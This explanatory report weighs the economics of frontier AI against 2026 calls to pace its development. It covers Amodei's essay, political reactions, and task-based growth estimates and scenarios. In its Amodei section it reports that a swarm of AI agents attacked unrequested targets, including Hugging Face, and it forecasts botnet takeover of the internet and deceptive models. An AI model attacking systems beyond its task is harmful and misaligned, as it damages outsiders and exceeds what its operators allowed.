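# Does the economic value of automating work justify continued frontier AI development?

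## What is the dispute, and who is asking for a slowdown?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A handful of companies do most of that work, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their models write software, answer customers' questions and draft documents. Increasingly they also work as agents, planning a job and carrying it out on a computer with little supervision. Investors are betting that such systems will take over a large part of the paid work that people now do. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has put its total addressable market (the revenue it would earn if every possible customer bought from it) at $30 trillion, as the critic Dave Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

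In the same year, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government for the means to slow the work down. The dispute is about whether the economic value of automating work justifies continuing at the present speed, and whether any company or country could slow down even if it wanted to.

### The economic terms

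Automation means having machines do tasks that people used to be paid to do. A task is usually only part of a job, so a bank that automates calls about lost cards with a chatbot may still need the same call-centre staff to handle complaints and fraud.

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is economists' usual measure of technical progress. A bakery with ten bakers and two ovens might make 1,000 loaves a day. If the owner doubles the number of bakers and ovens and gets 2,000 loaves, total factor productivity stays the same. If better scheduling software lets the original ten bakers and two ovens make 1,100 loaves, total factor productivity rises by 10%. So a country can raise its output by building data centres without raising its total factor productivity.

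The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It can also be calculated for a single firm. For example, a translation agency that earns $1 million a year and pays $600,000 of it to translators has a labour share of 60%. Suppose it then automates half the translating and pays the translators $300,000. If its income stays the same, the labour share falls to 30% and the translators are worse off as a group. If cheaper translation brings in enough business to triple the agency's income to $3 million, a 30% share gives the translators $900,000 in total, which is more than they earned before, even though their share is smaller.

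An external cost is harm from an activity that falls on people who neither chose it nor are paid for it. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river and ruins the catch of fishermen downstream. Similarly, criminals might use an AI product to break into a clinic that has never bought one, forcing the clinic to rebuild its patient records. That expense would not appear in the developer's accounts or prices. High sales therefore cannot settle the argument about frontier AI, because they show that buyers think a product is worth its price to them but don't measure losses to others, such as the clinic.

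### Four claims inside the economic case

People who defend the present pace on economic grounds tend to run four claims together:

- The gains from automation are large.
- Slowing down would forfeit those gains.
- Voluntary restraint cannot hold. (Voluntary restraint is a company's slowing or holding back of its own work when no law requires it.)
- The harm to outsiders is smaller than the gain.

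Each of these claims can be true or false without the others. Suppose, for illustration, that automation will add $1 trillion a year to world output once it arrives, and that a slowdown delays it by two years. The slowdown then costs about $2 trillion, which is only part of the gains, because the extra $1 trillion a year still comes afterwards. The rest would be lost only if something else happened during the delay, for instance if a rival country permanently took the market.

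Now suppose that those two years of extra speed also raise the expected damage to outsiders by $3 trillion. Going faster then leaves the world worse off, however large the gains look in the developers' accounts. If the extra damage is only $500 billion, going faster leaves the world better off. The decision should depend on the gains and harm that the extra speed adds, because comparing AI's total gains with its total harm can give the opposite answer.

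Developers are in a race when each moves faster than it would if it could trust the others to slow down. The weakness of voluntary restraint explains why one company might not stop by itself, but it doesn't show that the race is good for anyone. Companies can race over a small prize, as two supermarkets do when each matches the other's advertising and neither sells more. If voluntary restraint fails, that supports a law binding every company at least as well as it supports carrying on. Someone who wants to justify the present pace economically therefore has to show that the gains are large, that a slowdown would lose a good part of them, and that the added harm to outsiders is smaller than that loss.

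### Pause, pacing and ban

"Slowdown" covers proposals with very different costs. A pause is a temporary halt to building more capable models. Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models. A ban forbids some kind of system with no set end date, though its supporters may name conditions for lifting it.

A six-month pause would delay the gains from the next generation of models by roughly six months. Limiting the pace of development would also delay them, by an amount that depends on how strict the limit is. A ban on a future kind of system would still let companies automate work with existing models, but whatever the banned systems would have added would be lost for as long as the ban lasted. An estimate of the cost of one of these policies is therefore little help in estimating the cost of the other two.

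The best-known early call for a slowdown was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that month. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They also questioned whether society should automate away all jobs, including fulfilling ones. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed, but the leading developers went on building.

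In October 2025 the same institute organised a much shorter statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them. Their concerns ranged from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction.

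The next call came in July 2026, when employees of frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that it had 1,134 signatures on the day of its launch. By September it had 1,386. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They believe that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

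The signatories ask for less than the two earlier texts did. They want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need in order to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan pointed out, signing did not mean asking for a pause, or even for slower work now. That may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI could both officially endorse the statement while carrying on as before.

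The personal comments under *Pacing the Frontier* go further than the statement itself, and they differ from one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no single actor is willing to leave. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

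On the day of the launch, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued instead for giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He presented wide access as protection against a few companies and governments holding all the power. Meta's chief scientist, however, had signed the employees' statement.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, who had previously asked for a way to slow AI development, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast. This was a change of position. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going.

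Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Left unchecked, this progress could outpace efforts to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

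That forecast is his own judgement, and the range of six to twelve months is a guess about how fast AI abilities will grow. Still, it puts the argument in economic terms. Most people harmed by a hijacked internet would have had no part in building or buying the agents, so nearly all the damage would be an external cost.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense at the time because there was no good answer to how to use the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. In his view, slowing down to study their alignment (whether a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models now show many of the faults that researchers want to understand. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on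 alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

The argument is good for laboratory research, but it doesn't extend to laws and inspections. Time to write laws or set up inspections would have been useful in 2023 whatever models could do then, and Amodei himself says a slower pace now would allow public deliberation, among other things.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, continuous employee-level access so that others could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements between competitors difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach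 agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for the other companies.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the essay's international agreements from easier to harder: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing of models before release, then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", directly denying that a slowdown would forfeit the gains. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. Those treaties bound both sides, so the comparison supports a mutual slowdown but gives little support for one country slowing alone.

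In a follow-up two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he set out principles for a law that would slow it.

### Who agreed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had discussed little else of such importance in recent weeks, according to Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he thought rules and standards were not yet ready for development to continue as it was. He promised to admit evaluators too, and said publicly that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. Musk gave briefer support, replying that Amodei was "right".

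Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but mainly stressed that companies should also spread AI's benefits faster and that a handful of organisations should not control it.

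Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but distrusts the plan. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but supervisors have power because the state puts them in the banks and can levy heavy fines. Evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices at the company's invitation have neither advantage. Karpf argues that they will either earn what Anthropic's staff earn, from the same circle of funders, or earn a fraction of it and eventually apply for a job there. He has no evidence yet of this happening to the new evaluators, and bases the comparison on Arthur Andersen, Enron's accountants. His position shows that someone can accept some of the four claims and reject others. He agrees that companies will not restrain themselves for long, and concludes that governments should regulate them.

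### Who refused

President Trump responded the day after the essay appeared, during a trip to Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted some regulation without giving specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who, he said, were predicting things that would not happen. He gave no evidence that the warnings were exaggerated, and his argument that a slowdown would let China win assumes the United States would slow down alone, which Amodei did not propose.

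Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, also wanted to protect the lead over China, though he accepted the need for "some guardrails". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to act so that development could slow down. David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied to the chief executives that they set the pace, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. He implied that voluntary restraint could work, but did not address the obstacle that the employees had described in July, which is that each company expects the others to carry on.

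The Chinese government objected to a part of the essay meant to reassure American readers. Amodei had argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and he wanted the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" only disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry was blunter. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry saw proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

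China's position on a slowdown is less clear than some coverage suggests. White wrote that Guo had also ruled one out, but her quotes from him are about fearmongering and confrontation, and the Associated Press account that ABC News carried contains no such refusal. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

The Chinese complaint exposes a difficulty in the plan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, observed that Amodei wants China's cooperation in pacing AI while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem with the Associated Press, asking what China's cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts its access to the best computing power. The two governments have since made a small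 start. By November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei noted with approval.

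## How much could automating work add to the economy in the next few years?

Estimates of what AI could add to the US economy in the next few years run from about 1% to nearly a third of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, and how much it saves each time. Some companies prefer a much bigger number, the total wages of everyone whose work AI might do.

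### The wage bill

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, has called its potential market "absurdly large". According to the company's website, quoted in Fortune, US workers earn a total of around $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide earn around $60 trillion. Anthropic's $30 trillion addressable market also measures possible sales.

A wage bill gives investors a rough idea of what employers might pay for machines that replace their staff, but it doesn't measure how much richer those machines would make the world. If a shop replaces a bookkeeper paid $50,000 a year with software that costs $10,000 a year to run, the shop is $40,000 better off, she is $50,000 worse off, and the same bookkeeping gets done. If she never works again, society has spent $10,000 on running software and gained her free time. If she finds a job in which she produces $45,000 worth of something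 else, the economy gains $35,000 of output, not the $50,000 she used to earn.

AI companies couldn't expect to collect the whole $60 trillion either. If several of them sell equally good bookkeeping software, competition will push the price down from $50,000 towards the $10,000 it costs to run. Most of the saving then goes to the shop and its customers.

The wage bill can also understate the gain from automation. In *Life after work*, Mechanize's founders (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below what people need to survive. They still expect most people to become much better off, because people also earn income from investments. If they are right, the world's wage bill would shrink while its output grew, perhaps to many times today's level. Measuring the gain from automation therefore requires knowing what happens to output and to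 the cost of producing it.

### Acemoglu's estimate: about 1% in ten years

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated the gain by adding up savings task by task. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of all costs and becomes 30% cheaper, total costs fall by 2% × 30% = 0.6%, and total factor productivity rises by about the same amount. The rule is a good approximation when the changes are small and markets are competitive.

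For the United States over ten years, Acemoglu multiplied four numbers:

- **Tasks exposed to AI: 19.9%.** This is an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues of how much work language models could affect.
- **Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years: 23%.** Acemoglu took this from research on computer vision, the automated reading of images.
- **Saving in labour costs where firms use AI: 27%.** This comes from early studies of call-centre staff and of people doing writing tasks.
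- **Labour's share of the cost of the exposed tasks: 57%.** The rest of the cost is capital, which the 27% saving doesn't touch.

The first two numbers together give 4.6% of all tasks, or "about 5%" in the summary by MIT Sloan, the university's business school. All four give

19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%.

That is the rise in total factor productivity over the whole decade. GDP rises somewhat more, by roughly 1%, because firms invest more when investment pays better. In an economy of a little over $30 trillion, 1% is about $300 billion a year by the end of the decade. By comparison, Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7% gain in world GDP over ten years.

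Acemoglu's multiplication is sound, but two of his inputs look low for the AI of 2026. The 23% is for vision systems, which a firm often has to build and train for one use, whereas it can start using a language model by paying for a subscription. The 27% comes from models that could draft a letter or suggest a reply to a customer but couldn't carry out a job on their own. The method also leaves out new products and discoveries, since it counts only savings on work that people already do. But the estimate could also be too high. An employee who saves an hour may not use it to produce more, so a saving in an experiment may not show up in GDP.

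### A scaling study that gets 20%

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the Yale economist Merali put newer measurements into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain of about 20% over a decade. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as evaluating contracts or revising a financial report. Some worked alone, and the others used one of 13 language models, which Merali assigned at random. An acceptable answer earned $15 and a good one $30.

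People working with a model earned 81.3% more base pay per minute because they finished sooner, and they also got better marks. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%.

Merali then projected this forward. Workers with AI start out 1.813 times as productive as workers without it, and their task times fall by 8% a year. After five years, which Merali uses to represent the whole decade, they are 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.75 times as productive. That is a productivity gain of 175.1%, and Merali multiplies it by the exposed tasks and labour's share of their cost:

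19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 19.9%.

This calculation is wrong because Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, and Merali put in a productivity gain. The two are nearly the same for small changes, since a worker who is 10% more productive needs 9% less time. They differ widely for large changes. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive, a 175% gain, needs 36% of the time, so the saving is 64%. A saving of 175% is impossible because it would make the cost of the work negative.

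Merali also leaves out the share of exposed tasks worth automating (23%), on the assumption that running a model costs next to nothing compared with a professional's wage. The formula therefore counts gains from AI on every exposed task in the economy. The assumption is fair for computing costs, but firms also have to reorganise work, train staff and check results, and some will take years to do so.

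Correcting one or both of these steps gives the following gains over ten years:

| How the 2.75-fold productivity enters the formula | AI used on all exposed tasks | AI used on 23% of them |
|---|---|---|
| As a 175.1% saving (Merali) | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| As a 64% saving | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| As a logarithm, ln 2.75 ≈ 1.01 | 11.5% | 2.6% |

The 64% saving applies if people keep buying the same amount of everything, and the logarithm applies if they buy more of whatever gets cheaper, so that their total spending on it stays the same. People probably do something in between. Merali's measurements therefore imply a gain of between about 2% and 11% over the decade, depending mainly on how widely firms adopt AI.

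This method also limits how large the estimated gain can be. Labour on exposed tasks accounts for 19.9% × 57% ≈ 11% of all costs, so even if AI did that work for free, today's output would cost only 11% less to produce. The gain can be much larger only if AI can do more tasks or people buy far more of what it makes cheaper.

One of Merali's findings suggests that full automation could save more than the experiment measured. The best models scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks when they worked alone. People who used those models scored about 4.3, no better than people who used weak ones. Merali concludes that people's edits pulled good drafts down towards their own level. A firm that let the model do the whole task would have got better work and saved the wage.

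AI helped much less with tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But the participants had only a text chatbot with limited tools, so this result is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

### A model with three scenarios

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the US economy with and without AI up to the start of 2030. It describes three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) but gives no probabilities for them, so averaging them would be a mistake.

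Their productivity calculation is close to Acemoglu's. They start with the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect. They multiply it by the share of occasions on which people actually use AI for those tasks, so that if AI can review contracts but lawyers use it for four contracts in ten, the second share is 40%. Next comes the gain on each occasion, as a logarithm, and finally labour's 60% share of income. For the substantial scenario this gives

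0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or a rise of about 3% in total factor productivity. The logarithmic gain of 0.45 means that the work becomes 57% more productive.

The table shows what goes into each scenario and what comes out. "Cognitive" jobs are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of US workers. The dollar figures, at 2025 prices, come from the interactive version of the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

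| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
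| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
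| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP would be about $33.5 trillion without AI, based on each scenario's GDP figure and percentage gain. AI therefore adds roughly $0.5 trillion a year by 2030 in the modest scenario, $2.8 trillion in the substantial one and $10.9 trillion in the extreme one.

The modest scenario nearly reproduces Acemoglu's result, but in about four years instead of ten. AI does 4% of the economy's work in the modest scenario and 4.6% in Acemoglu's estimate, and productivity rises by 0.7% in both. To reach the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues multiply the tasks AI can affect by 2.5, the use of AI by 3 and the logarithmic gain by about 2.7, for a combined factor of about 20. None of these changes would look absurd alone, which is the main reason economists using almost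 the same formula can disagree so widely.

### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by 3.1% and GDP by 8.3%. Most of the difference comes from extra capital. When a firm automates a task, it needs computers, power and buildings to do what an employee did, while the employee can produce something else.

Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the substantial scenario would require about $16 trillion of additional capital by 2030, and the extreme one about $66 trillion. Nearly all of it would have to be built in three and a half years, because the scenarios hardly differ before the middle of 2026. The extreme scenario would therefore require investment equal to about half of US output in those years, on top of ordinary investment, though foreigners could finance some of it.

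Capital also wears out, at 5% a year in the model. In the substantial scenario, replacing the additional capital would cost about $0.8 trillion a year, reducing the yearly gain from $2.8 trillion to about $2 trillion. In the extreme scenario, it would cost about $3.3 trillion a year, reducing the gain from $10.9 trillion to about $7.6 trillion. These net figures are a better guide than GDP to what people could consume, but they still leave out the initial cost of building the capital.

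Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. They acknowledge that saving at historical rates would not supply that much capital within five years. They chose 3% because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors finance on a world market and companies can install in a year or two. If the capital stock grows by only 1% for every 1% rise, the GDP gain falls to 6.4% in the substantial scenario and 21.3% in the extreme one.

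Wages are even more sensitive to this assumption. With a 3% response, the average wage in 2030 is 2.1% higher than without AI in the substantial scenario and 9.7% higher in the extreme one. With a 1% response, it is 1.6% and 9.2% lower, respectively. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, so less of the gain reaches workers.

### What happens to workers

When a firm automates a task, it no longer pays a wage for that task, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, so labour's share of income falls in every scenario. In the extreme scenario, that share falls by a quarter and GDP rises by about a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, while owners of capital earn 81% more.

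The effects on workers also differ by occupation. In this model, AI directly affects only cognitive jobs. Other work, such as building, nursing assistance and driving, becomes more valuable because the rest of the economy needs more of it. For example, if architects can finish designs in half the time, builders have more to build. Firms then compete for builders, which raises their wages.

However, an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so Korinek and colleagues discount the effort that unemployed people spend looking for work outside their own group. An hour spent looking for a job in the other group counts as ten minutes spent looking in one's own in normal times, about five minutes in the substantial scenario, and less than two and a half in the extreme one. They make the discount steeper in those scenarios because changing occupation is probably harder when many people try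 it at once. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations lose workers faster than the others hire them.

The rise in unemployment among cognitive workers also depends on how fast their wages fall, because firms would keep most of their staff if pay dropped far enough straight away. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages close half the gap to their new level each year, but they say economists have no agreed figure for this. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust at once, they end up 42% lower than without AI and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages hardly move, 24% are unemployed. The 17.9% in the table depends on the assumed speed of adjustment, so it is less precise than it looks.

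A richer society could compensate the people who lose income. In the extreme scenario, the total gain is almost three times what cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore their income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues point out that there is no precedent for transfers this large in response to new technology.

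Smaller gains can be harder to share. The paper also includes a case in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces more workers and creates no new tasks for them, and the supply of capital is limited. GDP then rises by 7.2%, and workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

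### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will replace workers or help them, and how long someone who loses a job to AI will take to find another. They then ran the answers through the model.

The typical respondent thought that by 2030 AI would match a skilled professional on six of eight tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. But they expected people to use AI for only 40% of what it can do. For tasks that suit AI, about 30% of respondents thought it saves no time, and 49% thought it at least halves the time.

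Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, which is close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3% to 19%. On its website, Anthropic gives slightly higher numbers for the typical respondent, with GDP 10% higher and unemployment of about 5%.

Korinek and colleagues derived these figures by running the public's survey answers through their model, and nobody in the survey forecast GDP itself. Researchers who ask about growth directly get much lower numbers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%. The usual medium-term forecast is 2.0%,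 while Korinek and colleagues' model implies 5.3% in 2030.

So people who expect impressive AI don't necessarily expect an economic boom. They may be overlooking what their own views imply, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out. We can't tell which from the survey, but it does show that support for the substantial scenario comes from the model as well as the public.

### How far to trust the scenarios

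Anthropic has a stake in the results. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes both Korinek and McCrory, another of the paper's five authors, as Anthropic economists. They state that the views are their own. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it benefits if investors expect AI to transform the economy, though the prospect of nearly one in five office workers being out of a job is awkward for it to publicize.

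The affiliation matters more for the inputs than for the arithmetic, because anyone can check the arithmetic. Nobody can measure what AI will be able to do in 2030. Even the estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026 comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's own model. Korinek and colleagues consider that figure conservative.

Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on an early draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, which fits the amount of capital it would need. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data. Several wanted Anthropic to make clearer that the model excludes the extra demand from building data centres.

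More than one reviewer also thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, AI makes the economy larger, which increases spending on research, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The model has no separate mechanism for recursive self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues instead assume faster gains from AI in the more dramatic scenarios, and they stop at 2030, before any explosive growth could show up.

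The model also leaves out events that would make the outcome worse. It has no recessions or financial crises, so workers who lose their jobs don't cut their spending and cause further layoffs. It has no catastrophes either. The GDP figures therefore describe the gains from automation if nothing goes badly wrong, and are not a forecast of AI's overall effect on the economy.

### How much of the gain needs better models

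Only part of these gains depends on building stronger models, since firms could keep adopting existing ones. Korinek and colleagues' formula allows a rough estimate of what that would be worth.

By their estimate, AI could affect 14% of tasks in mid-2026, and the logarithmic gain at that date is 0.35 in the substantial scenario. Suppose both figures stayed there, but by 2030 people used AI for 40% of the work it can affect, as that scenario assumes. Productivity would then be about 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.40 × 0.35 ≈ 1.2% higher than without AI. The same formula gives 3.2% if the models keep improving, so existing models would deliver a little over a third of the gain. In the extreme scenario, they would deliver 2.3% out of 14.4%, or about a sixth.

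Both shares are probably too low, because the 14% reflects what people used AI for in late 2025, and models could already do more than that. Even so, most of the extreme scenario's gain depends on models that did not exist in mid-2026, while much of the substantial scenario's gain could come from wider use of earlier models.

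## Could full automation make growth explosive?

The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, with people still doing most of the work. Some economists expect much larger gains later, if machines can do all of it. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in modern times, which doubles output every 23 years. With full automation it might grow by 30% a year or more, which economists call explosive growth. Output would then double in less than three years and grow tenfold within nine.

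Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments and estimated about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They wrote it at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and later co-founded Mechanize, so they now have a financial stake in the answer.

### When a country can build its workers

A common formula for a country's output is

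Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where L is the number of workers, K is the amount of capital and A is the level of technology. Take a country with 100 workers and 100 machines, and set A to 1, so that output is 100. If the country builds another 100 machines, output rises only to 100^0.7 × 200^0.3 ≈ 123. With 1,000 machines it is about 200. Each new machine adds less than the one before because there are still only 100 people to work with them. Eventually the extra output barely pays for replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology improves.

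Now suppose that AI can do everything a worker does. L then counts AI workers as well as people, so the country can use its savings to buy more labour, which it couldn't do before. Doubling L and K together gives 200^0.7 × 200^0.3 = 200, so output doubles, and it doubles again each time L and K do.

Growth then depends mainly on how much the country invests and what it gets for the money:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − wear.

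US capital is worth about three and a half years of output, so each dollar of capital produces about $0.29 of output a year. If AI workers and their equipment produced no more than that per dollar, a country investing 20% of its output would add 5.7% to its capital each year and lose about 5% to wear, so its economy would hardly grow. To grow by 30% a year before wear, it would need each dollar of capital to produce $1.50 a year, about five times as much. Even if AI could do all work, then, growth would be explosive only if AI workers and their equipment were also cheap relative to what they produce.

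Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap. In their model, growth exceeds 30% if an AI worker as productive as the average American costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output invested. At 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a best guess that the human brain does 10^15 calculations per second. The match is fragile. If the brain does ten times as many, which is a high but serious estimate, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the country would have to invest everything it produces. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight.

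The $15,000 also covers only computing. An AI that lays bricks needs a robot, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000. If half of all AI workers needed a robot at that price, the average cost per AI worker would be $65,000, and the country would have to invest about 56% of its output. Robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them, but nobody knows by how much.

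Land and energy would limit growth eventually. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and people have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use resources more efficiently. That would mean building on farms and forests, which people might refuse to do. At 30% a year, output would grow a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so explosive growth could begin before these limits stopped it.

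### GATE

Epoch AI turned this argument into a simulation, *GATE* (2025), which anyone can run online with their own assumptions. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase the supply of effective computing power (computing power adjusted for software improvements). As that supply grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, and companies can run more digital workers on each task. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more chips.

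The model makes haste expensive. To add an amount I to a capital stock K, the economy has to spend

I + aI² ÷ 2K,

where a is roughly the number of years in which it could double its capital without serious trouble. If a is two years, adding 30% to the capital stock in one year costs 39% of that stock, so nearly a quarter of the spending is wasted.

In its basic form, *GATE* probably overestimates growth, because it assumes that a single planner decides all investment, knows how AI will develop and counts every benefit to society. Real investors know less, and they collect only part of the benefit from research that others can copy. Users can correct for both differences, but AI in the model always ends up able to do every task, even when the planner is uncertain. The model can therefore be used to estimate how fast an economy might grow on the way to full automation, but not whether full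 automation is possible. It also leaves out any effect of AI on general scientific and industrial research, which makes its growth estimates more conservative.

### When research feeds on itself

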